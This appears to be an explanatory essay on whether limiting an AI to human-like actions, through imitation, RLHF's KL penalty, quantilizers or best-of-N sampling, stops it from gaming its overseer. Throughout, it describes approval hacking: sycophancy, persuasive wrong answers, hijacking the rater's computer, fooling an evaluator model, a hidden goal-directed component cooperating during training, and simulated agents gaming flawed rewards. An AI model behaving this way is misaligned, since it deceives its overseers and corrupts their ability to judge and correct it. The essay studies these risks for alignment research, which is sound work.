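# Whether restricting an AI to human-like actions stops it from gaming or manipulating its overseer

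## Approval, imitation and how language models are trained on human ratings

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on human ratings. A person reads several answers to the same question and picks the best, and training then makes answers of that kind more likely. Suppose the question is whether two medicines are safe together, and the rater has ninety seconds and no background in pharmacology. An answer may win because it is right, or because it sounds confident and agrees with what the rater already half believed. The rater can rarely tell which in ninety seconds, so training rewards both kinds of answer.

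In the mid-2010s, some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, thought that restricting an AI to actions a human might plausibly take might remove much of the danger that it would deceive or exploit the person who rates it. Any rule that keeps an AI's behaviour close to what a human would plausibly do is a human-likeness constraint. At the time, nobody could test the idea on a capable system. Developers have since trained many language models on human ratings while keeping them close to a model that imitates human text. This method is similar enough to the original idea for the results to be relevant.

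### Doing what a person would approve of, or what a person would do

An AI's overseer is the person or system whose evaluations determine which actions the AI takes or is rewarded for in training. An approval-directed agent picks the action its overseer would rate highest, instead of pursuing an outcome of its own. The term comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In his essay *Approval directed agents*, on the website Arbital, the overseer is called Hugh and the agent Arthur. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each action if he thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. At chess, Arthur plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when Hugh is wrong. The weaker of the two therefore limits how good Arthur's decisions can be, although Hugh's imagined deliberation can include hours of thought and help from computers and assistants.

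Imitation is the other way to base an AI's behavior on a person. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, also by Christiano, describes a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. This appeals on safety grounds because a faithful copycat will not scheme to take over the world unless its user would. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend a version of this view against six arguments that an advanced imitator could cause human extinction.

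Imitation can go wrong, though, when an AI can copy a human's failures more closely than their successes. In Christiano's example, a human stacks toy blocks in about three seconds in 95% of trials, and the pile collapses in the rest. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks but can drop them exactly as the human does. By most natural measures of resemblance, the robot's best imitation is to drop the blocks every time. The trainer wants it to stack them slowly, which the human never demonstrates.

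An approval-directed robot would stack the blocks slowly, and Hugh would be content. The robot doesn't have to match human performance, but it does search for whatever Hugh rates highly, including things he rates highly by mistake. Both imitation and approval are limited by the overseer's abilities. Arbital's *Act based agents* says such systems have only as much foresight as the user.

### Approval hacking

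Approval hacking means earning high ratings by exploiting the overseer's errors, biases or blind spots instead of acting well. It doesn't require an intention to deceive, because a process that favours high scores will also favour any bad answers that score well. Christiano accepted this basic worry in his Arbital article *In defense of maximization*. He wrote that approval is only a proxy for good consequences, and that the two are especially likely to diverge at the extremes, where a maximiser searches.

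The mildest form of the behaviour is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a person when accuracy calls for disagreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) lists confirming a mistaken calculation and accepting a flawed premise as examples. A worse form is persuasive error, in which a wrong answer is presented in a way that makes the evaluator judge it right. The argument might play on a known human weakness, or the overseer might misunderstand a plan and expect impossibly good results from it. The most severe form is interference with the rating process itself. In Christiano's extreme case, a proposed action compromises the overseer's computer as soon as he looks at the proposal, and so takes control of the approval signal.

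Some of these grades are much more human-like than others. People flatter each other daily and quite a few argue dishonestly, but almost nobody writes a document that hijacks the reader's computer. Restricting an AI to human-like actions should help most against hijacking, and it is much less clear why it would help against flattery.

### From human text to a rated model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score well on a learned prediction of human ratings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version that most later accounts take as standard, which OpenAI used to build its InstructGPT model.

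The process begins with a model trained to predict the next word in human text. OpenAI started from GPT-3, which had learned from a broad sample of the internet. Such a model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a large untuned model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida and a deadline under a gambling law.

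About 40 contractors then wrote demonstrations of good answers, and OpenAI tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The tuned model served as the base policy. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, here each possible answer. A base policy is the model that generates proposals and that training stays close to, and it is usually a learned imitation of human text.

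For each of some 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. The difference between two answers' scores represents the log odds that a contractor would prefer one to the other, so an answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred.

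In the last step, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts. The reward model, rather than human raters, scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

Training maximises a score called the proxy reward, which differs from the true reward, the quality that the designers want. They differ because contractors' preferences are an imperfect guide to quality and the reward model doesn't capture those preferences perfectly. Figures from Ouyang and colleagues give a rough idea of the noise: their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by contractors whose ratings were not in the training data.

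If training pursued the proxy alone, the model could drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives this as the reason for adding a penalty. The quantity that training actually maximises is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, r is the reward model's score, and π and π_base are the probabilities that the trained model and the base policy give to that answer. The developers choose β. The larger it is, the more an answer loses for being likelier under the trained model than under the base policy.

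### What the penalty measures

The average of the logarithm in that formula over the trained model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain it in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* in terms of an observer who sees answers and tries to work out which of two models wrote them. If the trained model wrote them, the KL divergence is the amount of evidence for this that the observer can expect to collect. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

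Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one flattering and one frank, and that the base policy flatters 10% of the time and the trained model 50%. To an observer, each flattering answer is ln(0.5/0.1), or 1.61 nats, of evidence for the trained model, and each frank answer is ln(0.5/0.9), or −0.59 nats. The trained model gives each answer half the time, so its divergence from the base policy is the average of the two, 0.51 nats. A model that always flatters would have a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats. If the base policy never flattered, any flattery by the trained model would make the divergence infinite.

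That last case is why the measure appeals to people who worry about safety. It penalises behaviour that the base policy almost never shows very heavily, and behaviour that is merely uncommon far less. Developers apply it either as a KL penalty, which grows with each nat of divergence, or as a KL budget, which sets a fixed cap. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) adjusted β during training to reach a divergence of 6 nats in one writing task and 10 in another, for continuations only 24 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). By the arithmetic above, 10 nats is enough for the trained policy to always give an answer that the base policy gives about once in 22,000 attempts.

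The same experiments include a real case of hurried raters. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model, with a KL penalty, to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. They told raters to mark down inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. The trained model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 84% on news. They liked a crude baseline that copied the first three sentences even more. The researchers suspected that some raters were using copying as a quick test of accuracy because it is easy to check, and admitted that they had missed this during data collection.

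Whether this counts as approval hacking is debatable. The model did get higher ratings because raters took a shortcut. But copied sentences are usually true, and the researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, against 6 of 30 in each set for the untrained model. Christiano had predicted that an overseer who rates superficially should get a lackadaisical agent rather than a malicious one, which is similar to what happened here. The case does show that a KL penalty can do little about a habit the base policy already has, since the untrained model copied some of the time and training only had to make it copy more.

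### How far this tests the early claim

RLHF resembles the early proposals partly because some of the same people worked on both. Arbital's *Reward engineering* suggests that a learner could predict human judgments and use its predictions in place of the real ones, which is the idea of a reward model. Christiano also co-wrote both OpenAI papers. RLHF combines the two ways of grounding an AI in a person, since it seeks approval while staying close to an imitation. Evidence about RLHF is therefore relevant to the early proposals, though several differences limit how relevant it is.

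One question is who is being imitated. Cohen and colleagues distinguish the base policy from the trusted policy, which is the actual behaviour of the humans the AI is meant to resemble. Those humans need only be reliable about avoiding the particular bad outcomes at issue. In Christiano's scheme, the person to be imitated is Hugh, who is careful and knows what he is doing and why. A language model learns first from many people on the internet, including flatterers and swindlers, and then from a few dozen contractors, so it is hard to say whose behaviour would be the trusted policy, or whether anyone would want to trust it.

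Hugh also deliberates at length, whereas InstructGPT's overseer was a reward model fitted to quick rankings. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure aligns InstructGPT to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

RLHF also constrains the model less strictly than Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes. That proposal adds a third character, Eva, who tries to tell Arthur's work from Hugh's. Arthur is rewarded only for passing as Hugh, not for doing the task well, and the system can reject any action that Eva thinks a machine produced. RLHF has no such veto. A high enough proxy reward can outweigh the KL penalty for almost any departure from the base policy, so long as the base policy gives the answer some probability. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026)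 calls this penalty a last-resort hedge, because it limits the damage a faulty proxy can do without correcting the proxy. A defender of the early claim can fairly reply to bad results from RLHF that the constraint was loose. That reply is weaker where the bad behaviour was already common in human text, because a tighter limit would have allowed it too.

Finally, the reference model from which developers measure closeness has changed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the usual reference as a model that already encodes instruction-following and a sense of which responses are reasonable, and Lambert notes that it can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of how such training becomes unstable, resets the reference to the best model so far. A model can then stay within a fraction of a nat of its reference in every round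 and still end up far from anything a person wrote. Some developers have dropped the penalty altogether. According to *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026), they do so to allow larger shifts in behaviour, mostly when training on problems whose answers a program can check. Those runs have no human rater to flatter and no tie to human behaviour, so they provide little evidence for or against the claim. But many current assistants go through that kind of training as well as RLHF, so it is hard to attribute a finished product's habits to the ratings alone.

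## The early claim that a human-like AI would not game its overseer

Christiano made the claim piecemeal in a series of short essays, mostly from 2015 and early 2016, and he hedged nearly every version of it. In these essays he compared an AI that maximises approval with one that imitates a person, and looked for a design with the strengths of both.

### The case for maximising approval

Arbital's *In defense of maximization* describes a hypothetical AI that proposes a stream of actions. The overseer reviews a small fraction of them before the AI takes them, and the rest go ahead with no human involvement. Whether or not an action will be reviewed, the AI chooses the one the overseer would approve of most if he did review it. The essay probably dates from 2015, since *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, which Taylor and colleagues (2016) list under 19 September 2015, treats approval and imitation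 as subjects Christiano had recently written about.

Christiano worried that an AI could exploit its overseer through a misunderstood plan, a manipulative argument or an attack on the overseer's computer. He objected that a maximiser actively looks for such exploits, however unlikely they are, though he didn't claim that any of them was likely.

One of Christiano's four replies was that the overseer approves actions, not outcomes. An AI with the goal of making people smile might search through every possible future and choose a horrible one that technically meets the goal, a failure known as perverse instantiation. An AI that seeks approval for its next action has fewer ways to cheat, because it has to mislead or attack the person reviewing its proposal. Christiano found this problem much less troubling and apparently much easier to address.

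Two more replies use other AI systems. While the overseer evaluates a proposal, systems about as powerful as the one that made it could point out misunderstandings and raise the strongest objections, or he could moderate an argument between two systems with rival proposals. Before he looks at anything, slightly weaker systems could search the rating process for flaws. This search matters most for attacks like the one on his computer, where there may be no chance to repair the damage.

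The last reply is that if the overseer's approval also governed the steps of the AI's reasoning, he would try not to approve a step that searches for ways to mislead him. The regress has to stop somewhere, and Christiano hoped it could stop at routines weaker than the overseer. He thought the biggest open question was how far anyone could organise an AI this way.

These replies depend on good evaluation, and none requires the AI to behave like a human. The AI helpers might also have the same incentive to win approval as the system they are checking. Christiano judged the safeguards plausibly sufficient and said he had no credible concrete scenario in which maximisation was especially problematic, but he would feel more comfortable with a system that didn't apply its ingenuity to exploiting its users. In *Abstract approval-direction*, from 28 November 2015, he wrote that the incentive to manipulate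 operates only when a human looks at the AI's actions, but that the AI will then favour actions that distort the viewer's judgement. He noted that some researchers considered this a deal-breaker.

### Hugh, Arthur and Eva

Christiano thought that approval-seeking suited weak AI systems, which are unlikely to fool anyone, and that imitation suited very powerful ones, which can reproduce what a person does. Real systems would probably have uneven abilities, so one might be persuasive enough to manipulate its user but still unable to imitate them. The game in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* is meant to deal with that case by having the human act in ways that are easier to imitate.

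The task might be to write an explanatory document of a certain quality. In each round, Hugh and Arthur each write a document, and Eva, a second AI, guesses who wrote which. Hugh must always complete the task, but within that limit he tries to pass for Arthur. Arthur doesn't know what the task is, and his only instruction is to pass for Hugh. Eva has to be capable enough to learn to tell whether a document completes the task.

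Arthur can learn the task anyway, because Hugh always succeeds at it. If Arthur's documents are unclear, Eva can tell them from Hugh's, so Arthur has to write clearly to fool her. Hugh's part is to remove differences unrelated to success. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, which compares the game to a 2004 algorithm by Abbeel and Ng, gives the example of a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the AI can't learn to. Eva may decide that any player who collects a star is human. Arthur then spends his training trying to collect stars and scores badly, although he could have matched Hugh's score by other means. To prevent this, Hugh inspects Eva's rule, stops collecting stars and scores as well as he can without them. Eva then has to find another difference. With the toy blocks, Hugh would presumably learn to stack slowly.

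Play continues until somebody is stuck. If Eva can no longer tell Arthur from Hugh, Arthur has learned the task. Otherwise, she has found a way to divide the successful methods into a "Hugh" group that Arthur can't reach and an "Arthur" group that Hugh can't reach. Christiano described what the game can teach as the "intersection" of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities, meaning whatever both can do in ways that Eva can't distinguish. This may be much less than either can do alone. For example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, both can cross a room, but the intersection of their abilities includes no way to move.

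The incentive to manipulate depends on what the players are trying to achieve, and Arthur's success depends only on Eva's guess. Nobody rates his document, so flattering the reader gains him nothing unless Hugh would flatter too, and nobody rewards him for results in the world. Hugh does all the planning about how to get the task done. Christiano concluded that a carefully engineered catastrophe seemed much less likely under this arrangement. Eva also adds some protection. Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if she can recognise a catastrophic action, she can treat it as a sign of Arthur's work.

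In everyday use, Arthur would usually act alone. Occasionally the system would pause before carrying out his action and ask Hugh for his own, which Hugh would produce without seeing Arthur's. Eva then guesses which is which. A correct guess gives her 1 point and takes 1 from Arthur, and a wrong guess does the reverse. Arthur can't sway Hugh with a persuasive proposal, because Hugh doesn't see it before answering. But Eva does see it, and Arthur's whole reward depends on her guess. The game therefore gives Arthur an incentive to fool a machine instead of a human, and it protects people only as well as Eva can detect inhuman behaviour. Taylor and colleagues gave a simple example of how this could fail, in which an evaluator that understands grammar but not content trains an AI to write grammatical answers, whether or not they are correct.

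Christiano offered the game as a partial solution. He said Eva and Arthur would need to stay roughly equal in ability, and Hugh would have to understand Eva's model well enough to work within it. Because the intersection may be weak, he also expected to need bootstrapping, in which Hugh demonstrates tasks with help from AI assistants so that the next AI has something better to imitate. He was less sure how often bootstrapping would work here than with ordinary approval-directed agents.

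### Imitating a person's reasons

Christiano's *Imitation and justification* proposes training an AI to reproduce a person's reasons along with their actions. His example is the board game Go. An AI can learn by predicting human moves, but it may learn faster if the players also explain them, for instance by pointing out which groups of stones are dead. The AI learns to produce both a move and a justification for it. When it plays, it discards the justification and makes the move.

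The justifications also help an evaluator like Eva. A human may make a complicated move for a good reason that she can't work out, which makes it hard for her to penalise complicated moves made for no good reason. If humans always explain themselves, she can give a low score to complicated moves that don't serve any goal a human would claim to have. Single actions are especially hard to judge without this help. *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* points out that a classifier may easily tell a winning sequence of moves from a losing one but be unable to tell a good move from a bad one. The first step of a long plan in the real world presents the same difficulty.

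In a more elaborate version, one AI, Alice, proposes an action and justifies it, and another, Bob, criticises the justification. They argue informally, and nobody declares a winner. Sometimes a human plays one of the two parts, and an evaluator reads the whole transcript and predicts which players were human. Alice and Bob each aim to argue as a human would in their place. After training, the system stops the exchange as soon as Alice proposes an action, so Bob serves only to improve her training.

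Christiano probably stated the early claim most clearly when he wrote that this proposal seemed to have most of the advantages of approval-directed behaviour with "a minimal risk of perverse instantiation". He cautioned that imitating a human may be harder than solving the problem directly, and that it wasn't clear whether the human could always make himself easy enough to imitate. He also doubted that practical approval-directed systems would have serious trouble with perverse instantiation in the first place.

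He mentions a complication in the argument game as an advantage. If a typical human observer would always judge the human to have won the argument, Eva can use winning as a clue to who is human, so Alice and Bob will try to win as well. People who want to win arguments sometimes use rhetoric, and an AI that imitates them will learn to use it too. The AI can therefore learn to aim for persuasion even if no one rewards it for persuading.

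### Two versions of the claim

In both schemes the overseer's approval has no direct influence on what the AI does. The strict form of this can be called full imitation. *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* calls it conservative copying. The learner tries to do at least as well as the expert by every standard in some large class, so it has to stay close to what the expert does. A liberal learner would instead infer the expert's goals and pursue them in its own way. Christiano preferred to discuss the conservative kind because he didn't trust inferred values to judge behaviour wildly different from the expert's.

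Another design, approval-based selection, uses the imitator only to generate proposals and then picks the one the overseer would rate highest. Like full imitation, it limits the AI to things a human might do, but the two designs can behave very differently, so reassurance about the first does not automatically apply to the second. Suppose a careful adviser, asked about a weak business plan, would write a frank reply 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time. A faithful imitator would also flatter 10% of the time, whatever the overseer likes to hear. Now suppose a program draws ten replies from that imitator and returns the one the overseer would rate highest, and that he always prefers flattery. He gets a frank reply only if all ten are frank, which happens about 35% of the time. Selection therefore raises the rate of flattery from 10% to about 65%, even though the adviser might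 have written any of the replies.

Christiano's strongest reassurances are about full imitation. RLHF is closer to selecting actions by approval, and its KL penalty is a looser limit than imitation. Quantilizers, which sample at random from the best-scoring fraction of a base policy's actions, are a more cautious form of selection. Taylor and colleagues discussed human imitation and approval under separate headings in 2016, but even they began the discussion of approval by giving its apparent simplicity as a reason to want imitation.

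Both versions assume that the trusted humans would not manipulate the overseer if they were in the AI's position. In Christiano's schemes this is nearly true by construction. Arbital's *Against mimicry* suggests picturing the user operating the AI by remote control, still acting in his own interests. Hugh is both the person the AI imitates and the person it serves, so he has little reason to deceive himself. But most of the text that trains a language model comes from people writing for somebody else, often with something to gain from that person's approval, so the assumption is doubtful for flattery. Approval-based selection also needs a stronger assumption than imitation does. If people manipulate once in a hundred times, an imitator does so at the same rate, but selection can make it common. The section on flattery covers how often it appears in human writing and how selection affects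 it.

Both versions also assume there is a way to check whether behaviour is human-like. In Christiano's game Eva does the checking, and in RLHF the base policy's probabilities serve as the check. If the check is inaccurate, an AI can pass it with behaviour no human would show. A later section on imperfect models of human behaviour covers this possibility.

The argument for approval-based selection also assumes that choosing the highest-rated proposals doesn't undo the protection gained by keeping them human-like. The next section examines this assumption mathematically, and the experiments on misled evaluators test it on trained models.

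### Cohen's defence of pure imitation

Michael Cohen has given the most developed defence of full imitation, in a paper he and Hutter published in *AI Magazine*. Their central argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would be a very poor imitation on both counts, and easy to tell from a human. An advanced imitator will probably imitate well, so it probably won't do this. The more strongly training pushes it to be indistinguishable from humans, the safer it should be in this respect.

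Most of the objections they answer involve some part of the imitator pursuing aims of its own. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), Krueger argued that an AI trained on human decisions will probably learn some version of human planning, but won't learn it exactly. For example, a person might plan only a limited distance ahead, and the AI might infer the same process without the limit. It could then have reasons to seek power that no human in the training data had.

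Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to account for all of its data, and a model of people who plan in human ways most of the time but perfectly in a few special contexts would be needlessly complex. No human has behaved optimally in the sense of taking over the world to secure a goal, so the data contain no such behavior for that model to explain. An AI clever enough to take over the world should also be clever enough to notice the difference between human planning and optimal planning. This argument seems persuasive for a very good imitator but less so for a mediocre or partly trained one, which may have learned that people plan before learning how limited their planning is.

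Another objection is that a goal-directed component might form inside the imitator, cooperate during training to protect itself, and pursue its own aims once people start using the system. Cohen and Hutter adapt this from work by Hubinger and colleagues on a different kind of training. They argue that, to score well, such a component would have to leave the output to whatever part of the network predicts human behaviour. Its only useful contribution during training would be to approve that output every time, a task that takes no intelligence. Further training should therefore replace the component or put it to better use. They concede that this argument is not conclusive.

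They also doubt that simulating human planning is dangerous in itself. To predict what a businessman will do, an imitator might work out a plan that involves sending emails and spending money. But the plan is only a set of values in the computer's memory, and the objection doesn't explain why the imitator would carry it out. They respond similarly to the worry that an AI might come to predict its own words as part of a story about a superintelligence that conquers the world. A human author can write that the character succeeds, but doesn't know how to conquer the real world, so an imitation of the author won't contain a working plan.

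Cohen and Hutter also dispute an argument that Christiano himself made in 2016. He suggested that a powerful predictor might take seriously the hypothesis that intelligent beings outside our world were broadcasting its data, and that these beings might insert a few well-timed mistakes to gain influence here. Cohen and Hutter answer that such beings would need to hit on exactly the right data, and that a simpler hypothesis would explain the same data without them. Christiano thought his argument was only possibly correct for the systems people will actually build, but his confidence in imitation evidently had limits.

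This argument is only about human extinction, and avoiding that is a much weaker requirement than honesty. The argument works because no human has ever caused human extinction, so it offers little reassurance about flattery, which a good imitator should produce about as often as people do.

Cohen also does not extend the reassurance to every AI that stays near an imitator. Cohen and colleagues offer a theoretical guarantee for a KL limit, but it requires an unusually cautious imitator that nobody yet knows how to build efficiently, and demonstrators who never attempt the outcome in question. They describe the likely result as non-catastrophic and "decently-superhuman" performance.

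The practical objection to full imitation is that developers want more than it can give them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) accepts that an AI which imitates aligned humans well enough should be aligned too, but expects other methods to outperform it, because even a perfect imitator can do no better than its source. Imitators might still serve as research assistants on the way to something better. In *How common is imitation?* (February 2016), Christiano had written that the difficulty with scaling up imitation is that it may stop working, not that it becomes dangerous, and that people will then replace it or add to it. Language model developers added to it, and much of what they added was optimisation for approval.

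### Letting the present overseer judge the plan

Another answer is to accept that the AI will seek approval but change whose approval counts. Steven Byrnes revisited this idea in 2026 in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, was Christiano's later programme for building approval-directed agents. Byrnes doesn't think IDA's algorithms would work very well, but he thinks the underlying intuition may be worth saving.

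He starts from Abram Demski's 2018 discussion of wireheading, in which an agent tampers with the source of its reward. An agent that tries to maximise the output of a utility function stored in its memory has a reason to edit the function so that it returns a huge number. The remedy is to have the agent evaluate plans with its current function. A plan to edit the function then scores badly, because the current function assigns little value to what would follow.

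Demski applied the same reasoning to people. An agent that tries to obtain a high rating in the future has a reason to deceive or brainwash the overseer who will rate it. If the overseer instead scores each plan before the agent acts, he will give a low score to a plan to brainwash him, because he hasn't been brainwashed and doesn't want to be. *Abstract approval-direction* has a similar example, in which an AI considers taking apart its user's brain to learn what he wants. Christiano observed that an AI wouldn't need much intelligence to predict that the user would disapprove.

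This doesn't require the AI to resemble a human, and it removes much of the incentive for plans that would corrupt the overseer later. Demski saw two problems with it, and Byrnes agrees that they are serious. The first is that a person can't inspect the plans, because an AI would form them in terms that humans can't read and would need billions or trillions of evaluations. A learned substitute therefore has to evaluate them in the overseer's place, and it may differ from him in ways the AI can exploit. The second problem is competence, since the overseer may not understand the ideas being evaluated. Byrnes imagines an AI inventing nanotechnology that considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The overseer doesn't know what that means, so a faithful substitute for him won't know either.

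Byrnes adds an analogy with pride. Alex admires a man named Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval and could get it by tricking him into thinking that Alex is honest. If the trick worked, Hugh would be impressed. But as soon as Alex considers it, Alex imagines Hugh being appalled, and this makes the plan unattractive. Byrnes takes this as evidence that a capable mind can work this way, at least some of the time. He grants that other motives may outweigh Hugh's imagined disapproval. Asked whether the analogy leads to a way of building safe AI, he says he doesn't know.

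The analogy also depends on the imagined Hugh knowing that the plan is a trick, which he does because he is in Alex's head. An overseer who reads an AI's proposal knows only what is in the proposal, so judging it in advance doesn't help if the wording is deceptive. *MONA* (2025), which relies on an overseer's approval for foresight, acknowledges a similar gap in one variant of its method, which blocks exploits that the overseer would almost never carry out himself, but not those he might carry out without realising it. The reward model in RLHF has less information than the imagined Hugh, since it scores the finished text without access to why the language model wrote it.

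## What staying close to human behaviour guarantees mathematically

Suppose the base policy is perfect, so that for any prompt it gives each possible answer exactly as often as the trusted humans would. A later section drops this assumption. Selecting answers by approval can then only change how common each human answer is. How much more common it can make the bad ones depends heavily on the kind of limit.

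### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper as a safer alternative to an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. It takes three inputs: a base policy (here, human behaviour), a proxy reward and a fraction q between 0 and 1. The quantilizer ranks everything the base policy might do by proxy reward and keeps the top-ranked actions until their base probabilities add up to q. Then it picks one of these at random, weighted by base probability. With q = 1 it imitates the base policy. As q shrinks towards 0, it approaches an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action a human might conceivably take.

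The safety bound takes two steps to derive. The kept actions have a total base probability of q, and the quantilizer spreads all of its own probability over them, so it makes each of them 1/q times likelier. (An action that straddles the cut-off gets a smaller increase.) Every other action drops to zero. Writing p(a) for an action's probability under the base policy and P(a) for its probability under the quantilizer,

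P(a) ≤ p(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which can be any amount that isn't negative. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm. No probability has grown by more than a factor of 1/q, so the sum can't have either:

Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a) c(a)

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the base policy, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. The designers don't need to know c, so the bound covers manipulations nobody has thought of, and it holds however inaccurately the proxy reward scores them.

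*New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI meant to cure cancer. It could lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other fatal illness. People almost never attempt this, so a quantilizer based on human actions will rarely attempt it either, even if the plan scores very well.

No other rule with the same guarantee gets a higher expected proxy reward than a quantilizer. All of the harm might lie in a single action, so an agent that guarantees at most a 1/q-fold rise in expected harm for every possible c can't raise any action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. Within that limit, it gets the most expected proxy reward by raising the probability of the top-scoring actions by the full factor and dropping the rest, as a quantilizer does.

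### When the bound is worth having

A hundredfold rise in expected harm is tolerable only if the humans do very little harm. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. People's everyday choices may do a great deal of both good and harm, which roughly cancel out, and a quantilizer can multiply the harm without multiplying the good.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out when staying close to human behaviour matters. It treats the true reward as the proxy reward plus a hidden part that the designers left out, and assumes that human demonstrators lose at most k on the hidden part on average. The reasoning is that a good demonstrator may forget to mention a requirement but will usually follow it.

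If the proxy never underrates an action, so that the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer's expected hidden loss is at most k/q. No other strategy has a better guarantee. For example, if people lose k = 0.02 points on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could lose up to 2 points on average. It is sure to be worth using only if selection raises the proxy score by more than that.

The guarantee weakens if the proxy can also underrate actions. If it underrates them by at most c points, the possible loss grows by c(1 − q)/q, which is 99c when q = 0.01. Hidden benefits can mask hidden harms in the demonstrators' average, and selection may keep the harms and discard the benefits. If there is no limit to the hidden benefits or the hidden harms, only pure imitation has any guarantee. Suppose people take two actions equally often, one secretly worth a million points and the other secretly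 costing a million. Their average hidden loss is zero, but an agent that takes the bad action 60% of the time loses 200,000 points on average. (Where the harms have a limit and the benefits don't, the best guarantee belongs either to imitation or to straightforward maximisation.)

Raters underrate some things, such as a blunt answer that happens to be right, so c is unlikely to be zero. Manipulation of an overseer is therefore probably not the favourable case, even though the proxy overrates manipulation.

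Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies, using recordings of human play as the base distribution. Agents trained only to maximise the proxy gamed it every time. A car rewarded for being far to the right sat on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. A one-legged robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over, and a pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely.

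Quantilizers got a higher true reward than these agents on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only on the robot task, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than it on the other two. Oddly, pinball was the only task for which the theory gave any guarantee. Carey points out that his quantilizers were approximations learned from samples of human play, so the theoretical bound didn't strictly apply to them.

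### Drawing N answers and keeping the best

No one can rank everything a language model might write, but it is easy to draw N answers and return the one with the highest score. The online essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* treats this best-of-N selection as the natural way to build something like a quantilizer.

Best-of-N sampling can return an answer only if at least one of the N draws produced it, and the chance of that is at most N times the answer's base probability. Summing over all possible answers, expected harm rises at most N-fold. Best-of-100 therefore has the same upper bound on expected harm as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

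The divergence from the base policy also has a ceiling. As Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved,

KL ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N

The formula gives 3.6 nats for N = 100 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. It is not always exact, though earlier papers commonly treated it as such. Beirami and colleagues showed this with a model that gives two answers equally often, one better than the other. At most, selection can return the better answer every time, which is a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula keeps growing without limit as N increases. The formula is close to exact when each individual answer is very improbable and N is not too large, as is usually the case with long texts.

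*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous to the same extent that it becomes more powerful than the model it samples from, and that drawing many answers takes a lot of computation for a small gain in power. A reader replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that don't start from human behaviour, not safer than the underlying model. That seems right, and the comparison with those systems is the one that matters for the early claim about human-like AI.

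### The optimum under a KL penalty

RLHF changes the model itself instead of filtering its answers. The quantity it maximises, proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence, has an exact best solution:

π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The ideal trained model's probability for each answer is the base policy's probability times the exponential of the answer's scaled reward, divided by Z(x), the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

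To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives r = β ln(π*/π_base) + β ln Z. Substituting that into the quantity to be maximised leaves

β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the trained model π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) uses this identity to interpret training as updating a belief, with the base policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the same formula applies when a program checks the answers instead of a person, though practical algorithms only approximate the objective. π* is therefore the target of training, and a real model may fall well short of it.

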